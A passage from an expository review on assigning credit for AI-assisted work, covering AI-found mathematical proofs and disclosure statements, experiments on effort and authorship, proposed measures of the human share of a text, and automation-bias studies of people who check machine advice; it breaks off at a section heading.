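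In the same post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Xena Project noted that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything.

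Comparing the formal statement with the paper and noticing that it covers only a corollary requires a good deal of judgment, even if it takes ten minutes, whereas running the Lean code and seeing that it passes requires little. Someone who notices the gap deserves credit for checking, but not for discovering the proof. Journals treat referees similarly, since a referee who finds a serious error may be thanked in the paper but does not become an author.

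Tian and Narayanan apply this distinction to people who check an AI system's work. If a model supplies a key lemma and researchers verify it, the lemma is still an AI contribution, because verification does not change an argument's origin. Conversely, if researchers write a proof themselves but rely on an AI-generated lemma that nobody has checked, their careful work on the rest does not verify the theorem.

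Their scale for checking an argument has four levels: no complete check, a check by the authors or their collaborators, a check by an independent expert, and formal verification. Merely accepting responsibility for a paper does not reach the second level. This distinction is a useful correction to author lists, because ICMJE's fourth condition requires a promise of accountability, which is not evidence that anyone has checked the work.

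The information theorist Vincent Tan supplied better evidence. He used AI systems to explore proof strategies and refine lemmas for two papers, and stated in each that he had independently verified every mathematical statement and proof. Papailiopoulos used agents to calculate how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. He posed the question and steered the agents, but wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer that nobody had fully checked the argument when he released it. Papailiopoulos might qualify as an author under ICMJE's conditions, but he would not meet the norm that AGMAI describes.

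### What explaining the proof earns

Someone who rebuilds a machine's proof to explain it may find a missing assumption, or discover that a program tests something other than the theorem. In one of Tian and Narayanan's cases, GPT-5.6 Sol found a proof about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with guidance from a researcher, Wu, who then simplified the argument, developed a self-contained proof and wrote the paper. Wu's explanation deserves far more credit than language editing would, although the model found the original proof.

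AGMAI's recommendations depend heavily on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, they should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should release the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and support the work needed to understand the result. A clear plurality supported the recommendations in the group's survey of mathematicians, which had received over 600 replies.

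AGMAI holds that a person can take on the role of an author by coming to understand an argument, whereas King's proposal would give credit for the discovery to whatever produced it. Both can be right if a paper separates understanding an argument from discovering it. A mathematician who spends a month mastering a machine's proof has earned the right to present it and should be able to answer questions about it, but should not let readers assume that they found it.

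A clear explanation does not prove that its author understands the mathematics, because AI can write clear explanations too. People prepared the manuscripts for an earlier set of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with the same model that had found the arguments. *AI and Mathematical Research*, by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, concludes that a published result alone can no longer establish authorship or scientific competence. A seminar offers better evidence of understanding, since colleagues can ask why a step is necessary or what happens without one of the assumptions.

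### Describing AI's part component by component

Tian and Narayanan recommend that papers describe AI's role in formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. Where possible, researchers should describe this role for each important component, such as a lemma or a counterexample, instead of giving the whole paper one label. AI's role in even a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure if the lemma removed the main obstacle.

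A label such as "AI-assisted" can be true of a whole paper but conceal how much the researchers' contribution varied between its parts. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems produced the proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture under the researchers' general direction. The researchers contributed more to the paper's extension of the question from one bit of output to several, where they chose the constructions and computational questions and interpreted the evidence.

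Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits of credit between human and machine. The split would vary depending on whether one counted hours, words or proof steps, or judged originality or importance. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by contrast, proposes tracking the origin of each contribution so that software can assign fractional credit. Such records could show which system produced a lemma, but someone would still have to decide how much the lemma was worth compared with the question it helped to answer.

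Component descriptions also have limits. The contributions of a researcher and a model may be impossible to separate after a long exchange, and Tian and Narayanan then accept a description of the whole paper. They also relied on what researchers chose to disclose, and for 11 of their 24 entries they could not tell whether the model had worked from a direct prompt, a conversation or an automated search.

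Many mathematicians do not disclose whether they used AI. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined 152 new preprints in two fields over five days in September 2026. Of these, 85 had no statement about AI, 53 reported using it for the mathematics, eight reported only other uses such as language editing, and six reported no use. The count of 53 probably underestimates mathematical use, since mathematicians who made no statement may also have used AI.

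Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require statements on AI use for all new submissions by the end of 2026. That should reduce the number of papers with no statement, but editors will still have to trust what researchers write. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that nobody can enforce a rule requiring proof of human contribution, and that people will hide their use of AI as long as admitting it makes others trust them less. De Bie suggests that each statement name the model, the section or lemma it helped with, and whether it was used to explore ideas, prove results or review them. Readers could at least question an author about a statement that specific.

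## How people assign credit when they know AI was used

Psychologists have studied how people decide how much credit an author deserves when they know the author used AI. Their experiments show how people assign credit, which may differ from how they should. Effort matters much more in these decisions than it does in copyright law.

### The effort heuristic

People tend to rate something more highly when they believe it took more work. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) called this the effort heuristic and tested it in three experiments. In each one, participants judged the same objects but heard different accounts of how long the objects took to make.

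In the first experiment, participants read a poem and heard that the poet had spent either four or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 hours liked it more and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. The second experiment used two abstract paintings by the same artist. Half the participants heard that one had taken four hours and the other 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Participants tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

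In the third experiment, participants rated a piece of medieval armour that had supposedly taken a blacksmith 15 or 110 hours. Some saw a sharp image and others a blurred one. Participants gave higher ratings when the stated time was longer, and the difference was larger when the image was blurred. This suggests that people rely on effort most when they cannot easily judge quality. The finding is especially relevant to AI-assisted work such as diagnoses and legal rulings, which few patients or claimants can assess.

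The effect may be less general than these results suggest. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the first two experiments, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. The painting experiment replicated, but the poem experiment failed at the first attempt and gave mixed results in a revised version. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that how participants inferred quality from effort depended on whether they had in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent.

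Labels that mention AI seem to affect beliefs about effort too. In one experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, a representative sample of 709 Americans rated paintings with randomly assigned labels. They judged the first painting they saw to be less creative, less valuable and quicker to produce if it was labelled as AI-made. The lower ratings could come from an assumption that AI works quickly or from a dislike of AI. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* favours the first explanation for short online content, because people scrolling past it have little besides the label to judge the effort by.

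### Credit for the same contribution

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Each participant imagined writing a text at work with a partner, randomly assigned to be either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants then decided who should get authorship credit for 18 contributions, which varied in type, amount and initiative (whether the partner acted unprompted, and whether it wrote text or only made recommendations).

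The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship. The table gives the average scores for some of the contributions.

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
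| Checked facts | −1.95 | −1.72 | No |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

Participants generally gave an AI partner less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. On average, they considered a colleague who wrote half the text an equal author and an AI system that did so a secondary author. The gap depended partly on who took the initiative. An AI system that wrote a complete text on request got significantly less credit than one that did so unprompted, which suggests participants gave themselves some credit for asking. In their comments, some said the text would not exist without the person who requested it, or that a person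 still had to decide whether to publish it.

The survey partly supports both criteria. Participants rated the type of contribution as the most important consideration, and they gave more credit for changing a text's content than for improving its form. This fits the judgment-based criterion fairly well, since new ideas usually shape a text more than corrected punctuation does. But larger amounts of writing also earned more credit, and participants thought amount mattered more when the partner was human. Some said they were thinking of the effort a person puts in, while nobody mentioned effort by the AI.

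Participants gave fact-checking only an acknowledgement, whoever did it. Yet noticing that a report relies on the wrong year's figures may take excellent judgment and may overturn the report's conclusion. Participants were allocating authorship, so they may have valued such checking highly without considering it writing. Still, an organisation that rewards people mainly for authorship would give them little reason to check carefully.

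The study's sample and design limit how far these findings apply. All the participants worked for one company, nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI at work, and they judged imaginary cases. The scenarios addressed each participant as "you", which may have encouraged them to favour themselves.

Formosa and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about a human author who received help with a short novel. The help was slight, moderate or extensive, and came from either a person or an AI system. The more help the author received, the less participants regarded them as the novel's author and creator, and the less responsible they held them for it. These ratings did not depend on whether the helper was a person or an AI system. But participants gave a human helper more credit than an AI system for the same level of help.

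These results help explain the gap that He and colleagues found. On their scale, any credit a participant withheld from the AI went to the participant. Formosa and colleagues asked about the author and the helper separately, and the author got no more credit when the helper was a machine. Some of the credit that people withhold from AI may therefore go to nobody, and a writer may not be seen as the full author just because the assistant was "only a tool".

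### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

People also assign credit to themselves, for example when they fill in an author field or a disclosure form. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards to a friend as if they were visiting New York. Each participant wrote one postcard alone, edited an AI draft for another, chose an AI text for a third and was given one for the fourth. They then uploaded the postcards to a website, where they could type anything in the author field.

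Most participants thought that the AI-written postcards belonged more to the AI than to them, but only six or seven of the 30 named AI as an author or co-author for each of the three methods that involved it. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second experiment with 96 people, the mismatch was even larger when participants believed that a human ghostwriter had helped them, so it is not limited to AI.

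A postcard is a low-stakes test of honesty, because the name at the bottom mainly tells a friend who sent it. But the participants' reasons probably apply more widely. Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory. Some saw the AI as a tool, or thought it was enough for the sender to review the text. One worried that friends would be offended if they thought the sender could not be bothered to write. This person expected readers to see effort as a sign of affection, which disclosing the use of AI would have taken away.

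The experiment also bears on whether choosing an output is a real contribution. Participants felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they chose one, but choosing a draft made them feel no more in control than simply receiving one. Choosing may still involve judgment, because a person's feeling of control differs from their influence on the result, and few people have strong views about which holiday greeting is best.

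*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) draws on earlier research to list factors that may affect disclosure. Some concern the work itself, such as how much effort the writer made, whether they steered the text towards a definite goal, and whether they could have produced something similar without AI. Others are unrelated to who contributed what, such as the chance of detection, the penalty for a false claim, how readers might react, and whether other writers disclose. Fang and Lee did not test how these factors combine, but the list suggests that two writers who used AI in the same way could make different disclosure statements because only one fears the reader's reaction.

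### Honest mistakes about one's own contribution

Even writers who want to disclose all their AI use may misremember what came from the AI. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, participants who had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot correctly named the idea's source only about 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

One possible explanation is that people mistake the work of writing about an idea for the work of having it. Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error*, found a similar confusion in people working in pairs. The pairs took turns solving anagrams while doing an unrelated task, such as squeezing a handgrip. Participants more often claimed a partner's answer as their own if they had been exerting themselves during the problem and the exertion eased as the solution appeared. The unrelated effort seems to have made the answer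 feel like theirs.

Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how participants guessed when they had forgotten where an idea or sentence came from. Participants leaned towards saying that they had worked alone on ideas but had used AI for sentences. The same person might therefore take credit for a chatbot's idea and attribute their own sentence to AI, so readers cannot correct for such mistakes by assuming that everyone exaggerates their own contribution.

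Asking people how sure they are would not help much either. When the idea came from AI and the participant wrote the sentence, participants were, if anything, slightly more confident about the idea's source when they were wrong. They produced 40 short ideas about assigned problems in a single session, and could delete words from the chatbot's text but not rewrite it. Someone who has spent a year on a book may remember far better where its central idea came from. But an author who fills in a contribution form months after finishing a paper should still consult drafts and chat records from the time.

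Self-reports of contribution were unreliable for a different reason in each experiment. The postcard writers knew that AI had written the texts but mostly did not say so, which a clear rule and a specific question might change. The participants in the memory experiment were already trying to answer correctly, so a rule would not help them report what they did not remember.

### Full blame and partial credit

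Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argued that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. A person who uses AI to produce something good may deserve only part of the credit, because the machine supplied much of the skill and effort that normally earn it. But they may deserve full blame if the result is harmful, because being careless takes no skill or effort.

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system to write instructions for a patient who is going home, and sends them without reading them. The nurse deserves little credit for the writing, even if the instructions are clear and correct. But if they give the wrong dose, the nurse is still to blame, because checking the dose was the nurse's job.

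The asymmetry is harder to defend when the nurse does check. A nurse who notices the wrong dose and corrects it has done what the careless nurse failed to do, and should get credit. Observers may not give that credit, partly because a prevented mistake leaves nothing to see. Organisations that punish missed errors but ignore caught ones are unfair to the people who review AI outputs. Blame can also fall on people who had little control over the machine, which a later section discusses.

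The asymmetry is mainly a claim about what people deserve, and observers may not judge that way. In the study by Formosa and colleagues, participants held the novelist less responsible the more help the novelist received. Full blame would require responsibility to stay high. But nothing had gone wrong with the novel, so participants had no particular reason to ask who should have checked it.

### Does effort deserve the credit it gets?

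Observers may use effort as a cue even if effort does not deserve credit. The simplest argument that it does deserve credit is that effort is an accurate cue to quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology, notes that paintings, papers and books usually improve when people spend longer on them. An observer who cannot judge quality would then be sensible to reward effort.

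But effort then serves as evidence of something else that deserves credit, and it can be poor evidence. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports an experiment in which 35 people wrote advertising slogans under conditions that required more or less effort. The high-effort group rated their own slogans 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 in the low-effort group. Ratings from 24 independent judges did not differ significantly, averaging 2.54 and 2.48 for the two sets. This was a small study of a short task, but it shows that effort can raise people's opinion of their own work without improving the work. AI makes effort even weaker evidence, because it can produce in seconds a text that once took days.

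A better argument for crediting effort is that people have little control over their talent or luck, but more over how hard they try. If credit should depend on what people can control, it should follow effort, whatever the quality of the work. AI arguably makes this argument more persuasive, since someone's work may now be better only because they could afford a better model.

Some evidence suggests that people value effort for its own sake. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* replicated in several countries an effect called effort moralisation, in which people rate someone who works harder as more moral even though the extra work improves neither the quality nor the quantity of their output. If people valued effort only as a sign of quality, it should not matter once they know that the results are the same.

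This supports effort as a criterion, but those participants were judging a person's character. Someone can be admirably hard-working and still have had no influence on a particular result. Effort is also not the only thing a person controls. People often have as much control over whether they question a doubtful figure in an AI draft as over how long they spend reading it, and the time they can spend depends partly on their health and other commitments.

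## Measuring the human share of an AI-assisted work

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate a person's contribution from the text or its editing history. This might seem fairer than relying on contributors, who misremember what they did, or on observers, who often guess at effort. Most of these calculations give a percentage or score that looks like a share of the credit, but they count different things, including edits, information, goals and mouse clicks.

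### Counting edits

The oldest measures come from machine translation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined an edit rate that works roughly like this:

edit rate = smallest number of edits needed ÷ number of words in the correct version

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a run of words. In the human-targeted form of the measure, a person corrects the machine's output, and the rate shows how much they had to change.

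Suppose a machine translates a notice as "The claimant must not report changes in income within ten days", but the original says that the claimant must report them. One translator deletes "not", which is one edit in a corrected sentence of ten words, or 10%. Another overlooks the mistake but replaces "claimant" with "applicant", "report" with "declare" and "changes" with "shifts", which is three edits in eleven words, or 27%. The second translator's score is almost three times as high, although the notice is still wrong.

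Editing time has a different weakness. It gives some credit to a translator who thinks hard and changes nothing, but it also counts breaks as work.

Snover and colleagues wanted to grade machines, so they counted each edit against the machine. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) takes the same view of edits to a climate report that experts developed from an AI draft. Its "Retention" score is the share of the draft's sentences whose content survives in the final text, and its "Intervention" score is the share of the final text that matches nothing in the draft. A low Intervention score is good because the experts had less to add. If such a score is used to award credit, people earn more credit the worse their AI system is.

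*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* reports a study in which 30 beginners wrote spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Its index of human contribution gives 45% of the weight to changes in the text, 45% to changes in timing, and 5% each to changes in the voice and in whether the video pauses. The average human share was 33% when participants started from poor drafts and 7% when they started from good ones.

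The index correlated strongly with the time participants took (0.71, where 1 is a perfect match), slightly better than a plain count of changed characters (0.68). The researchers offered this as a first check that the index was valid. The correlation is good evidence that the index tracks effort, but not that it tracks judgment. Of the 664 descriptions that participants deleted from the poor drafts, 549 repeated a nearby one, and every deletion raised the human share. One of the better drafts included an instruction to turn a sheet of origami paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected this error, by changing a single number.

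### Counting information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a measure that ignores editing and asks how much of the output a person's input explains. It uses two terms from information theory:

- **Self-information** is how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the text *y* a probability *p*(*y*), its self-information is *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*). With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability.
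- **Mutual information** is how much of that surprise disappears once the model has seen the person's input *x*. It is *I*(*x*; *y*) = *I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*), where *I*(*y* | *x*) is the surprise that remains.

The human share is the mutual information between the prompt and the output, divided by the output's self-information. If an output carries 400 bits without the prompt and 300 bits given the prompt, the prompt accounts for 100 bits, and the human share is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%.

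Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and the abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 items of each kind. They gave language models a complete human text to polish, a summary to expand, a title, or, except for poems, only a subject of a few words. The measured human share fell in that order, as it should. Three annotators also judged which case had the larger human contribution in each of 1,500 pairs, and their majority view matched the measure 95.93% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other.

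They then applied the measure to real chatbot conversations. A user who pasted in a story and asked for it to be rewritten in the second person got a human share of 92.86%. Another, who asked for 50 words about an animal that was half elephant and half mouse, got 16.14%. The ranking is plausible if the first user wrote the story, but the measure would have given the same score to someone who had copied it from a website.

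The measure does not track effort, because a prompt that took a week to write scores the same as an identical one that took a minute. It does not track judgment either, because someone can lose credit even though their judgment has not changed. The human share falls when they ask for a longer text from the same title, or when the model's temperature is raised, a setting that makes its output more random and that they may not know about. Xie and colleagues expected both results, since both changes make the output depend less on the input.

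Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity, and note that selecting among outputs may be a significant creative contribution in copyright law. But a selection can count for very little when measured in bits, however good the reason for it. Picking one of 64 equally likely drafts supplies six bits (2⁶ = 64), which is 1.5% of a 400-bit text.

### Comparing the work with what a model would write anyway

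Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object that this measure starts from the wrong baseline. It compares the person's input with no input at all, but even the laziest user has to tell the model what to write. They took their alternative from a baseball statistic that rates players by how much better they are than a cheap replacement. In their method the replacement is a document that a language model writes from the task description alone, such as a headline. The procedure has five steps:

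1. The model writes the replacement document.
2. It extracts a list of facts from that document and another from the person's document.
3. It writes a new document from each list, and the researchers measure how surprising each one would be to a model that knew only the task.
4. If the version built from the person's facts is significantly more surprising, they remove some facts from both lists and repeat the third step.
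5. They stop when the difference is no longer significant. The score is the share of facts they had removed by then.

A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the facts had to be removed before the document looked like something the model could have written unaided. In a test on 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for articles by journalists and 0.0 for articles that the model wrote from the same headlines. Translating the journalists' articles into German or Korean and back barely changed the results, because the method does not score a document's own wording. This helps people who work out an argument in one language and have a model translate it into another.

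The method was less successful at ignoring the source of AI text. Articles written by a second model or run through a paraphrasing tool scored above zero, even though no person had added anything. Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem for paraphrased text by extracting facts in a stricter format, but did not remove it.

The score tracks how unusual the content is. A reporter who copies obscure figures from a press release could score well without assessing any of them. A student who thinks carefully and reaches a common conclusion may score close to zero, and school essays did score lower than news articles. The score also depends on the model. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have predicted more of what the journalists wrote. Sharma and colleagues say nobody should treat a score as proof of authorship or use it to penalise people.

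The method would be worse than useless for official decisions, because a benefits officer who applies the rules correctly should usually reach the result that a good model would predict.

### Tracing who set the goals

A student may type every word of an essay whose thesis came from a chatbot. To detect this, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, measured who set the goals rather than who wrote the words. Their system, CoTrace, uses language models to read the whole conversation. It divides each goal into requirements that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan, and scores how much each earlier message influenced each requirement. A message that states or changes the requirement gets 4 or 5 points, and one that only prompted it gets 1 to 3.

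Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, people accounted for 75–89% of the influence on goals, while the models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. An effort-based criterion would give these users almost no credit, whereas a goal-based one would give them most of it.

The models' share grew as the goals became more specific. The models rarely set the overall aim but often supplied detailed requirements, especially in technical work. In conversations with simulated users, the AI assistant originated 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the user gave only vague directions.

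In one study, ten people planned trips with a chatbot and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. After seeing it, they rated their own part in carrying out the plan an average of 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. One participant agreed with the final plan but realised they had not made the "micro decisions". The analysis may have corrected a false impression, but participants may also have adjusted their answers to fit the numbers they saw.

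CoTrace comes closest of these measures to the judgment-based criterion, because setting a requirement is one way of shaping a result. But it records only what people say in the conversation. It cannot distinguish a considered requirement from one typed on a whim, and it does not weigh requirements by importance. It also does not determine how much credit to give. When two graduate students used it to review how students had used AI on an assignment, they saw broadly similar patterns, but one gave a student 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

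### Maps of edited images

Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, studied image editing with a tool called Roop, which attaches the history of each edit to the part of the picture it affected. The user can accept or reject the AI system's suggestions, or brush over an area and describe a change. Roop then colours the picture from blue to red according to how much activity it recorded in each area. An area's score is:

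score = chat messages + previews + requests for similar options + 1 for a rejection + 1 for applying an edit

Roop ranks the areas within each session and gives every brushed area the maximum. The researchers used the map to find out how creators' own views differed from a record of their activity, and did not intend it as a measure of creative contribution.

Twenty people edited one picture with AI suggestions and another without. Fourteen rated their creative role lower with the suggestions, and the median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. Participants then marked the parts of the picture they considered their own, before seeing the map.

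Participants' explanations show why activity is a poor guide to contribution. One participant kept redirecting unsuitable suggestions for a street and felt they were "doing the heavy lifting". Another argued with the system about a road for just as long, but gave up and accepted its version, saying "you win", and regarded the road as mainly the AI system's work. A third had asked for zombies without a particular kind in mind, and thought the map gave them too much credit for how the zombies looked.

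### Random codes and a one-word veto

Two extreme cases show how poorly these measures capture a person's judgment. In one, a person pastes meaningless codes into a prompt and asks the model to copy them into an article, which adds nothing of value. In the other, an AI system helping a curator write an exhibition catalogue offers to add a chapter about a newly discovered letter. The curator recognises the letter as a forgery and types "No", which saves the catalogue from a serious error.

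| Measure | Random codes | One-word veto |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | Rises with every code added to a draft | Zero, because the text stays the same |
| Editing time | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Mutual information | High | Close to zero |
| Value over language model | Probably high, if the extraction step keeps the codes as facts | Close to zero, because the finished text does not mention the letter |
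| Goal-level contribution | Each code could count as a requirement set by the person | One requirement among many |
| Image map | The maximum, if the person brushes an area and asks for codes there | One point for the rejection |

Most of these entries follow from how the measures work, but Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested the effect of random codes on mutual information in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*. They had seven language models write news articles from titles. Adding eight random codes to the prompt raised the average human share by 13 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. In one comparison, a title with codes scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

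The codes score so well because a model can rarely guess them without the prompt but can easily copy them with it. Suppose the body of an article carries 400 bits, of which the prompt explains 40%, and the codes carry another 100 bits, of which it explains 95%. The prompt then explains 160 + 95 = 255 of 500 bits, and the human share rises from 40% to 51%. Xie and colleagues had tried to fool their measure by telling models to use rare words or imitate human writing, but this had little effect because those instructions contained no information for the model to copy.

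The veto has the opposite problem. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, the curator's answer carried one bit of information, so it can account for at most one bit of the catalogue. The calculation is correct, but it measures how hard the answer was to guess rather than how much depended on it.

Counterfactual influence is a better measure of what mattered. Someone could rerun the session from the same point with "Yes" and compare the two catalogues, one of which would contain a chapter about a forgery. But the codes would also count as influential, since the article would be different without them. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge which difference is important.

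### What logs can and cannot recover

People can use a log to correct their memories of who did what. One of Roop's users had marked some buildings as mostly the AI system's work, but decided the result was more of a collaboration after seeing in the history that they had given specific opinions about those buildings. A log can also show who first stated a requirement and which suggestions a person rejected, the kind of evidence Chinese courts ask for.

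A log cannot show who wrote a prompt, which limits the accuracy of any measure based on it. Amin and colleagues describe two people with identical logs, although one developed the claims in the prompt and the other pasted in a prompt that an AI system had written. Any method that uses only the log must give both people the same score. If their true shares are 80% and zero, the best score is 40%, which is wrong by 40 points for each person. A better model would not help, because it could learn only which history is more common. Drafts and revision histories from outside the conversation could help, if the person kept them.

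Logs also leave out most of people's reasons. Roop recorded the long argument about the road, but its user had to explain that they had given up. A log also cannot distinguish someone who read an AI draft and found it correct from someone who never read it. To tell them apart, an organisation would have to see what each does with a draft the organisation knows is wrong.

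## Automation bias and the reviewers who check AI advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have given people a machine that is usually right, made it fail at moments chosen in advance, and counted how many people noticed. Most participants have been pilots, doctors or students standing in for them, but a benefits officer who checks decisions drafted by AI faces the same difficulty in noticing occasional errors.

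Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose an AI system flags missing documents in benefit claims and drafts the decisions. An officer makes an omission error by overlooking a missing medical letter because the system did not flag it. Signing a drafted refusal for excess income is a commission error if a payslip in the file shows that the income was below the limit.

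### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

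Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of those events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of these students followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who saw only these totals would rightly conclude that the aid was useful, but would not learn that it had also led people to make mistakes they rarely made without it.

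### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation for automation bias is that following advice saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

In the same experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made them more accurate (correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors). Some trust is reasonable when a machine is usually right, but it leaves people less prepared for the times it is wrong. The students' self-reported effort was not significantly related to either kind of error.

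Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that people monitor automated systems poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Some of the experiments discussed below suggest that they were too pessimistic about training.

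Finally, a person may feel that the machine has taken over some of the responsibility. Students who felt this more strongly tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind.

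Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce the bias. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. Their accounts were also unreliable, because the pilots often "remembered" signals that would have confirmed a warning but had never appeared.

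### People who checked everything and still missed the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could study checking more closely because their software recorded every reading a participant opened. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. An aid suggested a diagnosis to 42 of them, while the other 14 worked without one.

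Participants had to click to see a tank level or flow rate, and each reading stayed on screen for only ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. They told participants that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without it identified the fault correctly. Seven of those 18 had not opened all the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had, but still ordered the wrong repair.

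These students might have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid more than the readings, or they might never have taken the readings in. To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran another experiment with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

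Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It separates effort from judgment more directly than any other finding in this research. A supervisor checking the activity log would have seen that these students completed every necessary check. But four of the five had not formed their own assessment, because they had not taken in the information they needed. They resemble the benefits officer who spends ninety minutes opening every document in a file and signs without forming a view of the claim.

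Someone who favours the effort-based criterion could reply that paying attention is also effort. In the first experiment, students who caught the error spent more time on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. But the students who caught it probably slowed down because they had noticed something was wrong. If so, the extra time resulted from their judgment, and making the other students look at each reading for longer might not have helped them.

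Effort still mattered, because 13 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice across the two experiments had skipped a necessary check. More thorough checking might have prevented almost half of these errors. The students also checked less when checking took more work, completing about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complicated ones. The evidence on people who made the necessary checks and still followed wrong advice comes from a small number of students, all of whom had known the system for only a few days.

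### Doctors who receive wrong advice

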